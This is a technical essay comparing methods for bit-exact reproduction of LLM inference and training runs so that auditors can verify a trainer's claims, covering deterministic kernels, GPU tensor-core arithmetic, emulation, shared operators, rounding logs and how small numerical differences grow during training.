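The best-known slowdown figures for batch-invariant generation, 61.5 and 34.35 per cent, are increases in running time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports them as throughput losses, which overstates the slowdown.

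The first figure comes from a Thinking Machines test in which one GPU running Qwen3-8B generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The deterministic version took 55 seconds at first, and 42 with a better attention kernel. LMSYS describes the increase from 26 to 42 seconds as a 61.5 per cent slowdown, which is equivalent to a 38 per cent loss of throughput.

LMSYS's own figure of 34.35 per cent is the average of six measurements, with two attention libraries and three text lengths, for 256 requests to Qwen3-8B on an H200 GPU. The slowdowns ranged from 24.4 to 46 per cent, and the average corresponds to a 26 per cent loss of throughput. The baseline was SGLang's normal mode with the same attention library. Because the two figures use different engines, text lengths and baselines, the gap between them doesn't measure how much SGLang's developers improved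 the kernels.

Gond and colleagues do use "slowdown" to mean lost throughput. On large sets of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second than its normal mode. In another test, the server produced 931 tokens per second with 11 requests running normally. When one of the 11 required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56 per cent, to about 415.

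### Checking tokens and redoing the wrong ones

LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, avoids most of this loss by generating text with the normal fast kernels and checking it afterwards. To check the text, it feeds a fixed number of recent tokens back through the model in one pass. The shape of this pass never changes, so its results are repeatable. LLM-42 keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the checking pass, and generates the rest again. It also overwrites the cached keys and values with those from the checking pass, because small differences in the cache could otherwise affect later tokens.

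Checking many tokens at once is much more efficient than generating them one by one, but after a mismatch, a longer stretch leaves more tokens to regenerate. In one test, the system regenerated 6.8 per cent of tokens when it checked 32 at a time, and 46 per cent when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together. In the example with 11 requests, the system then generated 911 tokens per second, only 2 per cent below its normal speed.

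In an audited reinforcement learning run, every answer must be repeatable, which removes the advantage of checking only a few. Xin and colleagues adapted LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and compared it with their own system, Detent. When every request had to be deterministic, Detent's throughput was 2.15 times LLM-42's on chat conversations and 1.22 times on long documents.

Detent keeps more of the fast kernels. Many of them are batch-invariant once their settings are fixed, but the engine normally changes the settings, or switches kernels, as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values that control these choices and fixes them before the server starts, using the values that are fastest for the expected workload. On Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, its average latency per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the standard engines, depending on the workload. The deterministic modes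 of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as the standard engines. The largest ratios came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, so they are higher than the slowdown from the arithmetic alone.

### One tree for generation and training

Even with batch invariance, the two engines can produce different results if they divide the model differently. The generation engine often uses tensor parallelism to generate text faster, while FSDP does each matrix multiplication on one GPU, so the two engines add some numbers in a different order.

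*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding numbers in the same balanced tree within and between GPUs. If a sum has eight parts, one GPU can compute the whole tree, two GPUs can each compute one half, or four can each compute one pair, and the order of addition stays the same. The method works when the number of GPUs is a power of two. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own all-reduce for it because NCCL's tree algorithm adds numbers in a chain within each machine.

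The tests covered Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, with fixed seeds and up to 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. On one set of problems, Qwen3-8B gave 12 different answers per problem with standard kernels and an average of 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels alone. With the tree-based kernels added, every model gave the same answer to a problem in every combination. The probabilities also matched bit for bit between vLLM on four GPUs and FSDP.

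On four H20 GPUs, Qwen3-8B took 22 to 63 per cent longer to generate text with the complete method than with standard BF16. Batch invariance accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of the increase, and the tree for another 5 to 30. The kernels were unoptimized, and their matrix multiplication reached 63 per cent of cuBLAS's throughput at large batch sizes.

The table converts the published figures to running time or latency relative to the baseline. The last row covers answers generated by random sampling during reinforcement learning.

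| Deterministic version | Test | Baseline | Published result | Times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines kernels | Matrix multiplication alone | cuBLAS | About 20% lower throughput | 1.25 |
| Thinking Machines kernels | 1,000 short answers, Qwen3-8B | Standard vLLM | 42 s instead of 26 s | 1.62 |
| SGLang | 256 requests, Qwen3-8B | SGLang, normal mode | 34.35% more time on average | 1.34 |
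| SGLang | 4,096 requests, Llama-3.1-8B | SGLang, normal mode | 24–36% lower throughput | 1.32–1.56 |
| SGLang | 11 requests, one deterministic | Same requests, normal mode | 56% lower throughput | About 2.2 |
| Tree-based and batch-invariant kernels | Qwen3-8B on four H20s | Standard BF16 | 22–63% more time | 1.22–1.63 |
| Detent | Three models on one to four H100s | SGLang, normal mode | 8–16% lower throughput | 1.09–1.19 |

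### Why laboratories want the engines to agree

Laboratories have a reason to pay some of this cost even if nobody audits them. In its simplest form, the update for a token that the model has written is

w ← w + η · A · ∇ log p_train(token)

where w stands for the weights, η for the learning rate, A for how much better the answer did than expected, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights. The rule assumes that the token came from the probabilities p_train. In practice it came from the generation engine's probabilities, p_gen, which differ slightly although both engines have the same weights.

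The average difference is small, at 0.0008 nats per token for standard vLLM in BF16, according to *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026). A nat is a unit for differences between natural logarithms of probabilities. But *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found some tokens for which the logarithms differed by nearly 1, so one engine's probability was almost 2.7 times the other's. In one answer, the generation engine wrote "The problem states that", but the training engine gave a 56 per cent probability to a colon and a line break after "states".

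Zhong and colleagues tested whether such differences matter by building a generation engine that matches FSDP bit for bit and using it to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on 64 H100s. With standard vLLM, the average training reward reached 0.574, then fell to 0.255 after step 280. With the matching engine, it kept rising, to 0.753. Xin and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model with standard SGLang, but none with Detent. Zhang and colleagues report 73 per cent test accuracy with matching engines and 60 per cent without, though they used only 64 test questions.

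A laboratory can also keep training stable without making the two engines agree exactly. Thinking Machines prevented a collapse by weighting each token by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities. Zhong and colleagues came close to the matching engine's results by limiting these weights and discarding answers with too much mismatch. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a laboratory will adopt exact kernels for its own benefit, as DeepSeek did for V4.

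### Replaying the text or logging it

To try to reproduce the generated text exactly, an auditor needs the usual training record plus the prompts, the seeds, the generation engine's version and settings, and the version of the weights that produced each token. The scores must also be repeatable, which is easy when a program compares a number with the right answer but harder when a language model does the scoring.

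LMSYS and the developers of slime, a reinforcement learning tool, made a complete run on Qwen3-8B repeatable. They combined SGLang's deterministic mode with deterministic settings in Megatron, PyTorch, NCCL and cuBLAS, and used FlashAttention-2 instead of FlashAttention-3 for its deterministic backward pass. Like AMD, they compared the curves of two runs rather than hashes of the weights, and the curves were identical. Xin and colleagues later found that answers in a newer version of SGLang's deterministic mode still changed when one request in the batch used a different sampling method from the rest. With Detent, they replayed 512 test answers from each of three models in other batches, and all of the answers were identical. The largest model had 70 billion parameters.

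Detent could also make exact checking more efficient. The probabilities it computes while writing an answer match, bit for bit, those it computes when reading the finished answer back in. An auditor could therefore feed in a logged answer, add the seeded noise at each position, and confirm that the logged token has the largest total. If this holds at every position, the engine would have written exactly that answer. According to Gond and colleagues, reading a whole answer at once is typically 10 to 100 times as efficient as generating it. The auditor would still need the same type of GPU and the same kernel settings.

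Alternatively, the trainer can log the generated tokens, and the auditor can treat them as fixed data. The auditor then replays only the weight updates, as in pretraining, and separately checks that the claimed model plausibly generated the answers, for example with statistical tests on the tokens. This lets the trainer keep its fast generation engine. The trainer has to log text from outside the model anyway, such as the web pages an agent reads.

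But a plausible answer may not be the first one the model gave. A trainer could generate 1,000 answers to a question, log the one that contains a behaviour it wants to plant, and discard the rest. The model did write that answer, so testing its tokens alone would not reveal the selection. Exact replay prevents this if the trainer does not control the seeds, for example because they come from a random number published after the trainer has committed to the prompts and starting weights. That would also partly solve Shavit's problem of committing to training data that does not exist yet, since the prompts, seeds and weights would determine the text.

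A plausibility check also lets the trainer log either of two tokens that are almost equally likely, and repeated choices of this kind could steer the text. The check cannot reliably show which version of the weights generated an answer if neighbouring versions give probabilities that differ by less than the normal mismatch between engines.

The log also doesn't record how much text the trainer generated and discarded. The discarded answers could have used far more GPU time than the logged ones, so an auditor who wants to enforce a limit on computation would need another way to measure the total.

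## Getting the same bits on different hardware

An auditor may not have the type of GPU that the trainer used. That type may be scarce or out of production, or the auditor may trust only chips from another supplier. Deterministic kernels don't solve this problem, because they make results repeatable only on one type of machine.

The order of additions often changes between GPU types, because libraries divide the work according to the number of cores and use different kernels for different chips. Even with the same order, the hardware can round differently. Tensor cores vary between generations, and so do the special function units, which approximate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots with lookup tables.

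Random numbers can also differ between GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues gave PyTorch the same seed on five types of GPU and got identical lists of random numbers up to a length of 40,960. When the list was one number longer, one of the GPUs produced a different list. Their language model needed longer lists for dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero, so they joined several short lists.

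Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran one prompt through the language model Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each of seven NVIDIA GPU models. The ten runs on each GPU model agreed bit for bit. Two versions of the A100 also agreed with each other, as did the H200 and two versions of the H100, which all share the Hopper design. All other pairs gave different results, including the A100 and the A40, which both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. The trainer therefore has to record the exact GPU model, not just its generation.

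### Arithmetic inside a tensor core

A tensor core multiplies two small matrices and adds the products to a running total, usually in FP32. For one output, with 16 products p1 to p16 and a running total c, it has to add 17 numbers. IEEE 754 prescribes the result of adding two numbers, but it does not settle how a chip should add 17 at once. Badash and colleagues worked out NVIDIA's method by feeding the hardware carefully chosen numbers. According to their model, a tensor core adds a group of numbers as follows:

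1. It multiplies each pair of inputs exactly, keeping all the digits.
2. It finds the largest exponent in the group and shifts every number to that scale.
3. It cuts off all digits beyond a fixed number of places.
4. It adds what is left as whole numbers, without further error.
5. It converts the sum to FP32, again cutting off any extra digits.

The order of the numbers within a group makes no difference, because the fourth step is exact. The result does depend on which numbers are in the group. If S stands for this procedure, the two generations compute

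Ampere: S( S(c, p1, …, p8), p9, …, p16 )

Hopper: S( c, p1, …, p16 )

To find the groups, the researchers gave a set of terms large values that cancelled, such as 2^20 and −2^20, and set every other term to 2^−20. If the hardware adds that set separately first, the large values cancel before the small ones are added, and the result is the same as if the set contained only zeros. On Ampere, the only set of two or more terms that behaved this way was the running total and the first eight products. Hopper adds all the terms in one stage.

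Badash and colleagues measured the precision by adding 1, −1 and a small third term. On Ampere, a third term of 2^−24 survived, but one three-quarters as large gave 0. Rounding to the nearest value would have given 2^−24, so the hardware must drop the extra digits. They describe this as a 24-bit internal significand on Ampere, and found 25 bits on Hopper. Their tests imply that these bits all come after the binary point. Cankaya's model of the A100 also keeps 24 places after the point.

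### An example that does not fit

Badash and colleagues introduce the problem with this sum of four FP16 products:

65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The exact answer is about 0.002. They report a result of 0 on the L40S, an NVIDIA Lovelace GPU, and 0.0020 on the A100, an Ampere GPU. But they later write that Lovelace tensor cores follow the same structure as Ampere's, in which case the two GPUs should agree. The table shows the sum worked through with their own models. The largest number, 65504, has a scale of 2^15.

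| | Ampere model | Hopper model |
|---|---|---|
| Places kept after the binary point | 24 | 25 |
| Smallest amount kept next to 65504 | 2^−9, about 0.00195 | 2^−10, about 0.00098 |
| What remains of each 0.001 | 0 | about 0.00098 |
| Total | 0 | about 0.00195 |

The L40S result fits the Ampere model. The A100 result does not, but it fits the Hopper model, whose total is 0.0020 to four decimal places. Badash and colleagues do not explain the A100 value. It may have come from a different GPU, or from a kernel that grouped the products differently. If the later tests are right, an A100 and an H100 would illustrate the problem better than an A100 and an L40S.

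Yang and colleagues instead assume that, for 16-bit inputs, one instruction adds its products exactly and rounds only once, when it adds their sum to the running total. On an H100, adding 1, −1 and 2^−26 in a single instruction would then give 2^−26, whereas the Hopper model of Badash and colleagues gives 0.

The cuBLAS comparisons by Yang and colleagues are consistent with their assumption but are weak evidence for it, because both programs in each comparison used the same tensor cores. Any truncation inside an instruction would have affected both equally. For the same reason, an auditor with the trainer's type of GPU can ignore this disagreement, but one who imitates the GPU in software has to know exactly which digits the GPU drops.

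### Emulating the GPU

Emulation means reproducing a GPU's arithmetic in software on an ordinary processor (CPU). Hawkeye, a system by Badash and colleagues, does this for the tensor cores of Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace GPUs. In tests on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 by 16 matrices, it matched the hardware bit for bit every time.

Hawkeye took 47 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in the 16-bit formats on an Apple M4 Pro, and 41 seconds in FP8. A GPU needs about 0.26 milliseconds at the 527 trillion operations per second that Gond and colleagues measured for cuBLAS. Hawkeye is therefore roughly 180,000 times slower and would need about two days to repeat one second of a GPU's work, which is too slow for whole segments. The parties to a dispute could still use it to settle their disagreement once they have narrowed it to a single matrix multiplication.

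Badash and colleagues write that they only need to know which GPU ran the computation. This is enough for one tensor-core instruction, but a large multiplication uses many, and how they are chained depends on the library. The researchers tested Hawkeye against kernels they wrote themselves, so an auditor checking a cuBLAS result also needs to know where cuBLAS split the sum. Hawkeye does not cover attention, convolutions, complete models, distributed training or chips from other manufacturers.

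Cankaya built an emulator for complete transformer blocks, using Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Matrix multiplication was only part of the job:

- He tested the special function units with every possible 32-bit input and stored their answers. The table for exponentials alone takes up 4 gigabytes.
- The emulator has to round wherever the GPU writes a BF16 number to memory.
- NVIDIA's compiler sometimes merges a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which then rounds once instead of twice, so the emulator has to do the same.
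- PyTorch's normalization kernel adds numbers in an order that changes between versions.
- For each GPU model, Cankaya made a catalogue of the kernels that cuBLAS chooses for different matrix shapes.

The emulator matched all the intermediate values of the feed-forward block, the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately, on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. On the A100, it also matched all 71 million values that Cankaya checked in an attention block with 4,000 tokens, and it matched a forward pass through the full model. These results were for kernels from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source matrix library, or cuBLAS kernels in the catalogue. The main exception was on the H100 with a text of 100 tokens, where 37.9 per cent of the values in one multiplication differed because cuBLAS used a proprietary kernel whose order of addition Cankaya had not worked out. At 250 tokens and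 above, all the values matched.

### Five things to record

Cankaya argues that an auditor can reproduce inference, the use of a finished model, without asking the operator to adopt slower kernels. His tests used the standard versions of vLLM and of Hugging Face Transformers, another common program for running language models, with no deterministic settings switched on. Results varied between identical runs only when a kernel used atomic additions, which happened with some models whose weights were stored as low-precision integers. If no kernel does this, he says, the operator has to record five things:

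1. The exact GPU model.
2. The weights, in the number format that the program used.
3. The parallel layout, separately for reading prompts and for generating text.
4. The versions of all software, and any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at each forward pass.

The first four rarely change while a server is running, and the fifth adds one whole number per forward pass. If a server reads some prompts and writes answers to others in the same pass, it also has to record which is which and how long each text is. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming system, changed the values inside a model on an A100 by 1 to 5 per cent, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

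Cankaya's list covers only the arithmetic. The longer list in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) is for reproducing the text itself, and includes the version of the program that splits text into tokens. The paper also warns that a full record is not "an unconditional guarantee", since an operation may still vary or two machines may not be equivalent.

An auditor who replays on a different GPU without emulation can detect fewer false claims. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100, changing the attention software or the format of the weights caused differences 5 to 27 times as large as those between the GPUs. But changing the batch size, or the number of GPUs that shared the model, caused differences about as large as those from the hardware, so the replay could not reveal a false claim about either. With exact emulation, the auditor can detect any false claim that changes even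 one bit of the result.

Cankaya expects emulation to be affordable if the auditor checks a random sample. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the records are false. The chance that a sample of 3,200 records includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3200 ≈ 0.96

and this hardly depends on how many records there are in total. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, he estimates that checking 3,200 texts a day would take about three server CPUs at full speed, and at least ten times as many with emulation. That may be optimistic. At Hawkeye's speed on the M4 Pro, the same work would take about 16,000 processors, although the M4 Pro is a much smaller chip and Hawkeye's code is not optimized.

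Cankaya did not test training or claim that his result extends to it. His result requires that no kernel use atomic additions, and the default backward pass often uses them. With deterministic kernels, the same reasoning should apply to training, because arithmetic with a fixed order and fixed rounding has only one possible result. But the trainer would also have to record the order in which gradients are added across micro-batches and GPUs, and the emulator would need to cover the backward pass and the optimizer. Errors would also matter more than in inference, where each check starts from known weights, because one wrong bit in a training step enters the weights and affects the rest of the segment.

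### Rebuilding a closed library

To write kernels that match cuBLAS bit for bit, Yang and colleagues built a table for each GPU type and library generation. Each table maps the shape of a multiplication to details of its arithmetic, including where the library splits the sum, how many products each instruction takes, which format holds the subtotals, and whether a short leftover step comes first or last.

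The tables can cover an unlimited number of shapes because cuBLAS chooses from a limited number of methods. For matrix-vector multiplication, for example, the researchers sent 8.25 million queries to the part of cuBLAS that selects the method and recorded every method it returned.

Besides their tests on the GB300, Yang and colleagues compared their kernels with cuBLAS on about 627,000 shapes on the GB200 and 649,000 on the H100. The results matched in 99.8 per cent of comparisons on each GPU. Yang and colleagues attribute all the mismatches to the cuBLAS bug that leaves products out of a sum.

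Because of that bug, cuBLAS 13.1 on a GB300 can split a sum of 8,648 products into nine parts of 960 each, leaving out the last eight products. If every product is 1, the result is 8,640 instead of 8,648. Version 12.8 computes the same sum correctly. On an H100, the bug affects other lengths, such as 11,528. In these cases, an auditor using a correct kernel would get a different result from an honest trainer, so the auditor would have to reproduce the bug. It probably affects few training runs, because PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication does not use the faulty routine.

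The trainer can keep using cuBLAS at full speed and only has to record the GPU model, library version and matrix shapes. The auditor needs a table for every combination of GPU and library that trainers use, and someone has to update the tables when NVIDIA releases a new version of cuBLAS. An auditor with the same GPU and library could run cuBLAS itself. A rebuilt version is more useful to an auditor who can't run the original library, doesn't trust closed software, or wants to give an emulator the right order of addition.

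Yang and colleagues suggest that two machines with the same description should produce the same bits, but they did not test this, because they compared each GPU type only with itself. If tensor cores of different generations truncate at different places, as Badash and colleagues found, the same description can still lead to different results. The method therefore removes only the differences that come from the library, and the auditor needs matching tensor cores or an emulator to remove the rest. The method also covers only matrix multiplication.

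### One order on every chip

The trainer and auditor can instead agree to use operators that give the same result on every GPU. Arun and colleagues built RepOps, a library of such operators, for the dispute method in *Verde*. It performs floating-point operations in the same order on all hardware and includes every operator needed for the small language model DistilBERT and the Llama family.

For matrices with dimensions above 1,024, RepOps added less than 30 per cent to the running time of PyTorch's usual operators on various GPUs. For a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on an A100, it added around 60 per cent in both inference and training. In Verde, at least two parties run the whole training, so the total computation is about 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 times that of one ordinary run. A cryptographic proof of correct training would take far more, at least 10,000 times the original computation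 according to Arun and colleagues.

A larger model might slow down by more than 60 per cent. If two chips round differently within a tensor-core instruction, fixing the order between instructions isn't enough to make their results match. To get the same bits on both Ampere and Hopper, a library has to avoid that rounding, for example by doing its sums on the GPU's ordinary cores. These follow IEEE 754 for each addition, but Badash and colleagues note that tensor cores are at least ten times as fast for some calculations. The slowdown compared with a fast BF16 run could therefore be much larger than the RepOps figures suggest.

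A library can also use integers, whose sums need no rounding and come out the same in any order. Baker and colleagues point out that the order still matters if a total exceeds the largest value the format can hold and the hardware keeps it at that maximum. OPEN-1B used integers for much of its arithmetic, and its training steps took several times as long as usual.

Shared operators simplify the audit because the auditor can use any supported GPU and compare hashes, without an emulator or a catalogue of kernels. But the trainer has to adopt the operators before training begins, so they can't help with a run already completed using ordinary kernels. The trainer also has to accept the slowdown for the entire run, even if the auditor checks only a small part of it.

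### Logging how numbers round

Srivastava and colleagues allow small differences between GPUs' results and remove them by rounding. The trainer calculates each layer's output in FP64 and then rounds it to FP32, in both the forward and the backward pass. FP64 numbers are about 537 million times closer together than FP32 numbers, so rounding usually removes a small difference between two GPUs' results. The difference remains when the two results fall on either side of the point halfway between two neighbouring FP32 numbers. The trainer therefore logs how numbers were rounded, and the auditor uses the log to round them the same way.

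The table shows an example in which a layer's output is slightly above 1, where neighbouring FP32 numbers are 2^−23 apart. All values are in steps of this size, counted up from 1. The second column shows two results on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and the third shows two results close to an FP32 number. The differences between the GPUs are larger than usual to make them easier to see.

| | Near a boundary | Near an FP32 number |
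|---|---|---|
| Trainer's FP64 result | 0.5001 | 0.9999 |
| Trainer's rounded result | 1 | 1 |
| Distance that the trainer's value moved | 0.4999 | 0.0001 |
| Log entry, with a threshold of 0.25 | Up | Ignore |
| Auditor's FP64 result | 0.4999 | 1.0001 |
| Auditor's result without the log | 0 | 1 |
| Auditor's result with the log | 1 | 1 |

Near the boundary, rounding would turn a difference of 0.0002 steps into a whole step. The auditor avoids this by reading "up" in the log and rounding to 1 instead of 0.

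The third column shows why the trainer must not log every rounding direction. The trainer's value also rounded up there, from 0.9999 to 1, but the auditor's value is already slightly above 1, so a logged "up" would move it to 2. The trainer therefore logs a direction only if rounding moved the value by more than a threshold. The safe threshold depends on how much results can differ between the GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues found thresholds of 0.305 steps for a convolution, 0.465 for a linear layer (a matrix multiplication) and 0.499 for normalization.

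They tested the method on every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs: the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, for 100 passes through its data, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on Shakespeare's works. In both cases, the auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly. With ordinary training or with rounding alone, the weights drifted apart.

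The log has one entry for each number a layer outputs. Each entry has three possible values (up, down or ignore), so five fit into one byte, because 3^5 = 243 is less than 256. After compression, the log for one training step took about 20 megabytes for GPT-2 and 96 megabytes for ResNet-50, or about 7.5 terabytes for the complete ResNet-50 run. The auditor used only about 21 entries out of roughly 92 million in a GPT-2 step, but the trainer could not tell in advance which ones would matter.

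Rounding to fewer digits reduced the number of corrections and eventually eliminated them in these tests. It also took longer, and it can't guarantee a match, because any form of rounding has boundaries that two results can straddle.

A dishonest trainer could also falsify the log. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this offers little opportunity to cheat, because so few values fall close enough to a boundary for the auditor to need correcting. But their rule doesn't require the auditor to check that a value is close to a boundary before following the log. An auditor with a value of 0.1 steps and a log entry of "up" would round to 1, although no honest GPU would have rounded that way. The auditor could prevent this by following the log only when the value's distance from a boundary is within the difference expected between hardware.

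### The cost of higher precision

According to Srivastava and colleagues, their method takes the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as the original training, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. These factors come from the following times for one step:

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without rounding or writing the log to disk | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |

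The researchers do not state the precision of the original training. If it also ran in FP64, the factors include the overhead of rounding and logging but not that of the higher precision. The code was an unoptimized prototype, and even the baseline was slow. A GPT-2 step processed only 512 tokens, which takes about 360 billion operations at the usual estimate of six per weight per token. The step took 8 seconds, so the baseline ran at about 45 billion operations per second, more than 10,000 times slower than the cuBLAS rate measured by Gond and colleagues. The factors are therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a well-optimized run.

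FP64 would be a serious obstacle for the largest models, which laboratories train mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. An FP64 number takes 8 bytes and a BF16 number takes 2, so the layer outputs need four times as much memory, and the GPU has to move four times as much data. Multiplication also needs much more circuitry. Long multiplication of two 53-bit FP64 significands involves 53 × 53 = 2,809 single-bit products, compared with 8 × 8 = 64 for BF16, so a chip can fit far more BF16 multipliers into the same area. If FP64 training ran at a tenth of the usual speed, a three-month run would take two and a half years on the same cluster.

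The log would also be too large. GPT-2's log took about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a log for DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion training tokens would fill about 1.3 million terabytes, and a model with more and wider layers would need more space per token. A trainer with deterministic kernels might avoid storing the whole log by rerunning only the segments the auditor chooses and logging them then. The trainer would still have had to do the original training in higher precision with the same rounding.

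A faster version might calculate in FP32 and round to BF16, which many training kernels already do. The log would then have to correct far more values, because FP32 is only 65,536 times finer than BF16. This version could also fail when positive and negative numbers nearly cancel. The earlier example of such a sum had a typical error of 1.6 per cent in FP32, while neighbouring BF16 numbers are at most 0.8 per cent apart. Two GPUs could therefore differ by more than one BF16 step, and an "up" or "down" entry in the log corrects only one step. Srivastava and colleagues tested their method only with FP64 arithmetic.

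### What each method asks for

The table compares the four methods. The costs have different baselines, so they do not rank the methods by speed.

| Method | Trainer's part | Auditor's part | Tested on | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Avoid atomic additions; record the GPU, software, layout and shapes | Imitate the GPU on a CPU | Single 16 by 16 products; forward pass of a 4-billion-parameter model | Auditor: 41–53 s for one large matrix multiplication |
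| Rebuilt cuBLAS | Use cuBLAS; record the GPU, version and shapes | Run matching kernels on the same type of tensor core | Matrix multiplication on GB300, GB200 and H100, each compared with itself | Auditor: 56–93% of cuBLAS's speed for large multiplications on a GB300 |
| RepOps | Use the shared operators for the whole run | Use the same operators on any supported GPU | Matrix multiplication on various GPUs; 1-billion-parameter Llama on an A100 | Both: under 30% more time for large multiplications, about 60% for the Llama model |
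| Rounding log | Train in FP64, round every layer's output, keep the log | Repeat in FP64 and follow the log | ResNet-50 and GPT-2 on three GPU types | Trainer: 1.2–1.4 times as long; auditor: 1.3–1.7 times; about 20 MB of log per GPT-2 step |

In these tests, only the rounding log has reproduced complete training runs on other types of GPU, and the models were small. The other methods are closer to what large trainers use today, but emulation and the rebuilt library have not yet covered a whole model's backward pass.

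The auditor's simplest option is to use the same GPU model as the trainer, which leaves the software and the parallel layout to match. Cankaya got identical results from A100s at two different cloud providers, so the auditor doesn't need the trainer's own chips. Using the same GPU model is less practical for an auditor who has to check many companies with different chips and custom kernels. *DiFR* (2025), a study of how to check inference when results vary, concludes that such an auditor will probably still need statistical tests.

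## How small differences grow as training continues

Two honest training runs that round differently are almost identical after one step. Each later step starts from the previous step's weights, so the difference carries over and can grow. An auditor who can't reproduce the trainer's results bit for bit needs to know how fast that difference grows.

### What one step does to a difference

Suppose two runs use the same batches, and one of their weights differs by d(t) before step t. Each run subtracts η times its gradient, and the gradients differ slightly because the weights do. For a small d(t), they differ by about h · d(t), where h is the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the weight changes. Rounding adds a new difference e(t). After the step, the difference is

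d(t+1) = (1 − η · h) · d(t) + e(t)

For a whole network, the Hessian H, a matrix of curvatures, replaces h, and the factor becomes I − ηH. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) use this factor in *The Butterfly Effect* to calculate how a difference would grow if the curvature stayed the same.

In a gentle valley of the loss, h is positive and the factor lies between −1 and 1, so the difference shrinks. On a ridge, h is negative and the difference grows. It also grows in a valley so steep that η · h is above 2, because each run then overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than before.

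A loss with a single weight shows the first two cases. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, use

L(w) = w⁴/4 − w²/2

which has valleys at −1 and 1 and a ridge at 0. Its curvature is 3w² − 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the factor is 1.01 on the ridge and 0.98 at the bottom of either valley. If one run starts at 10^−7 and another at −10^−7, the gap between them grows by 1 per cent per step at first. After 2,000 steps, one run is almost exactly at 1 and the other at −1. Their weights are then opposite, but both have a loss of −0.25.

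### The growth formula

Write the factor as 1 + g and suppose that g and the new rounding noise e are the same at every step. Two runs that start with identical weights then differ after k steps by

d(k) = e · (1 + (1+g) + (1+g)² + … + (1+g)^(k−1)) = e · ((1+g)^k − 1) / g

The largest term is the noise from the first step, which has had the most time to grow. The table uses e = 10^−7 and gives differences as a fraction of the overall size of the weights. These values are illustrative, not measured from a real run.

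| Steps | Shrinking, g = −0.01 | No growth, g = 0 | Growing, g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00000096 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 0.0000063 | 0.00001 | 0.000017 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.21 |

If a difference of one ten-thousandth grows by 1 per cent per step, it is still less than three ten-thousandths after 100 steps, but it reaches about 2 after 1,000 steps.

The formula assumes that the noise always pushes in the same direction. If the noise is random and independent at each step, much of it cancels, but the difference still grows exponentially. For g = 0.01, the typical difference is about 0.0000018 after 100 steps and 0.015 after 1,000.

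More precise arithmetic delays this growth but doesn't stop it. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a difference δ reaches size one after about log(1/δ)/Λ steps, where Λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average logarithmic growth per step. In this example Λ is ln 1.01, or about 0.00995. A single difference of 10^−7 therefore takes about 1,620 steps to reach size one, and a difference a thousand times smaller takes only about 700 more.

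### Where the linear picture fails

The growth rate varies because it depends on the learning rate, which usually changes during training, and on the curvature of the loss, which changes as the weights move. With Adam, the runs also differ in the optimizer's running averages, which carry the effect of earlier noise into later updates.

Jiménez-González and colleagues found that tiny differences in starting weights can grow exponentially when the learning rate is very high. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units to recognize handwritten digits, using the full dataset for every update to remove randomness. They then trained copies whose starting weights differed by at most 10^−8. With a learning rate of 10, far above the usual range, the distance between copies nearly doubled with each update, on average. In the example they plot, this continued for about 30 updates before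 the distance levelled off. They saw no exponential growth at small learning rates.

The formula also doesn't capture the levelling off. Once two runs are far apart, the curvature at one no longer predicts the gradient at the other, and the distance between them can't keep multiplying.

Kwok and colleagues measured the distance between training runs of ResNet-20, a small image network, and did not find exponential growth. The distance was also nearly the same whatever the size of the initial disturbance, whereas the linear formula predicts that a disturbance ten times as large will produce ten times the distance. Rapid early growth followed by levelling off could produce this pattern, but the researchers leave the cause open. The formula is therefore a guide only to short stretches of training.

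### Jumps

In some parts of a training step, the program chooses between options, and a tiny difference can change which one it takes. The effect then doesn't depend on how small the difference was.

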